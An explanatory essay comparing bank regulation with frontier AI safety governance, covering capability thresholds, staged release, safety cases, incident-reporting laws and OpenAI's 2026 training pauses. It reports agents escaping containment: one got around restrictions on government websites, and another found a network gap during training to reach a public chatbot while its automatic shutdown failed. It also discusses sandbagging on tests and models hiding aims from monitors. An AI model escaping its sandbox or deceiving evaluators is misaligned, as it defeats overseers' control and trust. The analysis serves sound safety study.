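In *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) compared rules for how a bank's target leverage should change with volatility. They simulated a market with one bank, one fund that does not borrow, and random outside shocks. If volatility halves, for example, a bank's target leverage of 10 would rise to 20 under a value-at-risk rule, stay at 10 under a constant rule, and drop to 5 under a rule that exactly reverses value-at-risk. They judged each rule by the average size of the system's large losses at a given average leverage, because leverage also funds useful lending.

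A value-at-risk rule did best when the bank was small, its average leverage was low and the outside shocks were large. A small bank hardly moves the market, so it can reasonably treat volatility as external. When the bank was large or its leverage was high, a rule close to constant leverage did better. Rules that require banks to borrow more when volatility rises can also backfire, because the bank's buying can push up both prices and volatility, which then allows it to borrow even more. Making the bank adjust its leverage more slowly greatly reduced systemic risk.

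### Building capital in good times

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital, usually up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, that regulators require when credit is growing fast and release when trouble comes. Suppose a bank has 100 of risk-weighted assets and 11 of capital, with a basic capital requirement of 10% and a buffer of 1%. It then loses 1 of capital. If the buffer stays in force, the remaining 10 supports only about 91 of assets, so the bank has to shrink. If regulators release the buffer, the same capital supports 100 of assets.

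Drawing on their model, Brunnermeier and Sannikov warn that badly set capital requirements can easily do harm, because they may force banks to cut back in a downturn while having little effect on leverage in good times. Banks may not fear hitting the limit enough to build up sufficient capital beforehand. Brunnermeier and Sannikov favour rules that encourage banks to build up capital in good times and that relax in bad ones. They also argue that limits on dividends should depend on the capital of the whole sector, since payouts by strong banks can destabilise a system in which others are weak. The Federal Reserve took a similar approach in June 2020, when it capped dividends and stopped share buybacks at all large American banks.

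The pandemic was the first big test of releasing the buffer. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut it from 1% to zero, and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Many other countries had little or nothing to release, including the United States, which had never raised its buffer above zero. Cyril Couaillier and colleagues at the European Central Bank later found that banks with little capital above their requirements lent less than other banks, even after allowing for government support. Banks seem reluctant to use capital even when regulators permit it, perhaps because they expect to have to rebuild it. Government loan guarantees also make it hard to isolate the effect of the release.

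Raising the buffer in good times is politically harder, because regulators must impose costs when nothing is wrong. Extra capital may make loans more expensive, and some borrowing will move to hedge funds and other lenders the rules don't cover. The Bank of England now aims for a buffer of 2% even when risks are ordinary, so it does not have to recognise a boom in time.

### Stress tests and Silicon Valley Bank

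In a stress test, regulators calculate how much a bank would lose in an imagined crisis. This can reveal risks that are hard to see when markets are calm, but only for the crises that the regulators imagine.

In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, unemployment rose to 10% and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell below 1%. Yields had also fallen in recent recessions, because the Fed had cut interest rates to fight them. Bonds gain value when yields fall, so a large holding of long-term bonds looked like protection in this scenario. Yields instead rose from about 1.5% to almost 4% during 2022, enough for a ten-year bond to lose about a fifth of its value. The Fed had tested banks against rising rates in its milder "adverse" scenario for 2015, but Congress stopped requiring adverse scenarios in 2018.

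Silicon Valley Bank's deposits had tripled in two years, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds. At the end of 2022 it had about $16 billion of capital and $212 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of only 13. It also had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its capital. Subtracting them would have left about $1 billion of capital, so the plain leverage ratio was also misleading. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

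A better stress-test scenario would not have been enough to save the bank. Regulators had loosened the rules for banks of its size, and it was not due for a Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. According to the Fed's April 2023 review of the failure, the bank's internal models had shown too much interest-rate risk. The bank responded in 2022 by assuming that depositors would leave their money in place for longer, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk.

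Regulators can make bank stress tests harder to game by varying the scenarios and keeping their models secret. Banks object that this makes their capital requirements too unpredictable to plan for, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models. Critics worry that banks will then choose assets that do well in the test, much as an AI developer can train a model on cases that closely resemble those in an evaluation.

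### Limits triggered by what an AI can do

AI companies' closest equivalent to a leverage cap is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop, even if nobody has been hurt. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how a company should set the thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies that twelve companies have published.

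OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

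OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached this level, and confirmed it on 1 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The company cited both the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, so these measures were only partly a response to capability. But OpenAI restricted Astra even though the model had not taken part in the break-in.

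A capability threshold works when readings are calm because good behaviour doesn't count in a model's favour. It also protects against abrupt failures if the company stops before the model can cause one. It is less reliable if the model can recognise tests and deliberately do badly on them, or if nobody thought to test its most dangerous ability. Acting on preliminary evidence, as OpenAI did with Astra, gives some protection against tests that understate a model's ability.

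Companies also write and interpret these limits themselves. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Outsiders cannot easily check whether either company is right about its own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping altogether.

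### Staged release and safety cases

Staged release limits the damage from an unexpected failure, if the damage stays within the stage where the failure occurs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the stages in detail. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

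| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Training the model to behave well, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Many more users, tasks and environments | Training, filters and investigation after the fact |

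Isolation does not rely on the model's good intentions, and OpenAI says it cannot yet depend on training alone to prevent harm during research. The company relies more on the model behaving well at later stages, where the model can do more damage. If a model were concealing its aims, staged release would therefore protect people less once the model had left isolation, so the reviews would have to catch it before then.

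For a review to do this, the developer needs to give reasons beyond a model's clean record for thinking it is safe. A safety case sets out such reasons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument should be defensible, meaning that a critic can examine each step.

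A safety case is useful partly because it makes assumptions explicit. Suppose a developer relies on two barriers, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a shared fault also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, the combined risk is about 11 times as high. A critic who reads the safety case can ask what the barriers have in common, whereas a clean record of a few hundred attempts would look much the same with or without the shared fault.

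A safety case is supposed to show that a system is safe without relying on its quiet record, but it can become mere paperwork if the people preparing it rely on that record anyway. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after thirty years of flying.

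### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with ten days for a death.

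California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year.

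Most of the events that trigger these duties involve actual harm, so the laws mainly improve outcome monitoring. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's list is slightly broader. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that discovers such deception may therefore have to report it even though nobody has been hurt.

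Neither law gives regulators a collection of near-miss reports like the one NASA keeps for aviation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies both laws. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might evade oversight. OpenAI's disclosure policy goes further than the legal definitions. According to 日本時事新聞, the company investigates safeguard failures whether or not they cause harm, and any employee can propose publishing an incident.

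Reports can still arrive late. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on an Australian government statistics website, but the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

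On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a training task in which it was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no live connection. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes how the agent found a gap in the network restrictions, reached a public chatbot and asked it for help with the task.

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports. In August, OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert was highest-priority, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

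OpenAI then extended the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. It announced this on 25 September, just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. OpenAI decided to resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and its testers had attacked the system again to look for others.

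In its incident report, as quoted by IANS, the company identified a false assumption in its argument for safety: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the attempt on this occasion, but did not stop it.

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

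According to OpenAI, the pause ended on 1 October, after the company had added blocks in two independent layers of the network. It did not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and planned a new run with further work on the model's behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, now without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes how the company had used its strongest models to look for ways out of the environment.

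In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. The second feature is useful because it keeps a model from working unwatched when the safeguard breaks. If staff had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have had less than 20 minutes in total instead of almost three hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. OpenAI also had an automatic shutdown in September, and nobody can be sure that a shutdown system works until people have practised using it under realistic conditions.

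### How much the pause proves

OpenAI acted on a warning that had caused no reported damage. It stopped its most valuable work for 11 days while competing with Anthropic and Google, and it published an unflattering account of why. That was better than NASA's response after foam hit a booster in October 2002, which was to keep launching. But this is one case, and it came after the Hugging Face break-in and a Senate investigation, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to look careful. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and resume. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

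The pause began with an alert. If the agent had reached the internet without the monitors noticing, the run would have continued and the outside world would have heard nothing. The episode is therefore evidence about how one company responds to a failure it can see, not about how often failures go unseen or what would happen if the first failure were unrecoverable. The August pause is a slightly better example of caution without a warning, because OpenAI restricted Astra for what it might be able to do.

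Armstrong's worry about restarting an AI after each alarm also applies to training a fresh model, since the new training may only make the model better at avoiding the monitors. The stronger isolation should help even if that happens.

### When should precautions end?

Critics of precaution argue that if calm is not evidence of safety, no amount of calm can justify lifting a restriction. Narayanan makes a similar point in his remark about preparing for aliens. An open-ended rule also has the drawback of lost learning, which worried Wildavsky. Airports began limiting liquids in hand luggage in 2006, after police foiled a bomb plot, and some still do twenty years later. An airport cannot easily tell whether a quiet year means the rule is working or nobody was planning an attack.

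A safeguard's cost can be compared with the losses it is expected to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a $200 billion disaster. If that chance is 2% a year, the safeguard prevents $2 billion of expected losses a year and is worth having. If research lowers the estimate to 0.5%, it prevents only $0.5 billion and is no longer worth its cost. The break-even chance is 1%. Some of the costs of AI safeguards are already known. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

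This calculation works badly for human extinction, because someone who puts a high enough value on avoiding extinction can justify any precaution against any risk of it, however small. But a pause can also carry large risks, such as delaying a treatment for a deadly disease or letting a less careful developer take the lead. Including them prevents the calculation from always favouring more delay, although people will disagree about how large those risks are.

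Another safeguard is to decide in advance what evidence would end a precaution. To end its September pause, OpenAI had to fix a known gap, then look for others and find none. A period without incidents was not one of the conditions. Such conditions can be met when the problem is a hole in a network. If the worry is that a model is hiding its aims, nobody yet knows which tests would be enough, so a rule that requires proof of good aims could become a permanent ban. A limit on what the model can access is easier to define and to lift in stages.

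In finance, precautions have often weakened during calm periods. Regulators loosened the rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size about four years before it failed. AI companies face similar pressure from competitors, since a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while others may catch up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal that all leading developers be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed limits, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. Governments may not impose such a check soon. Condon quotes President Trump as saying, about the September pause, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
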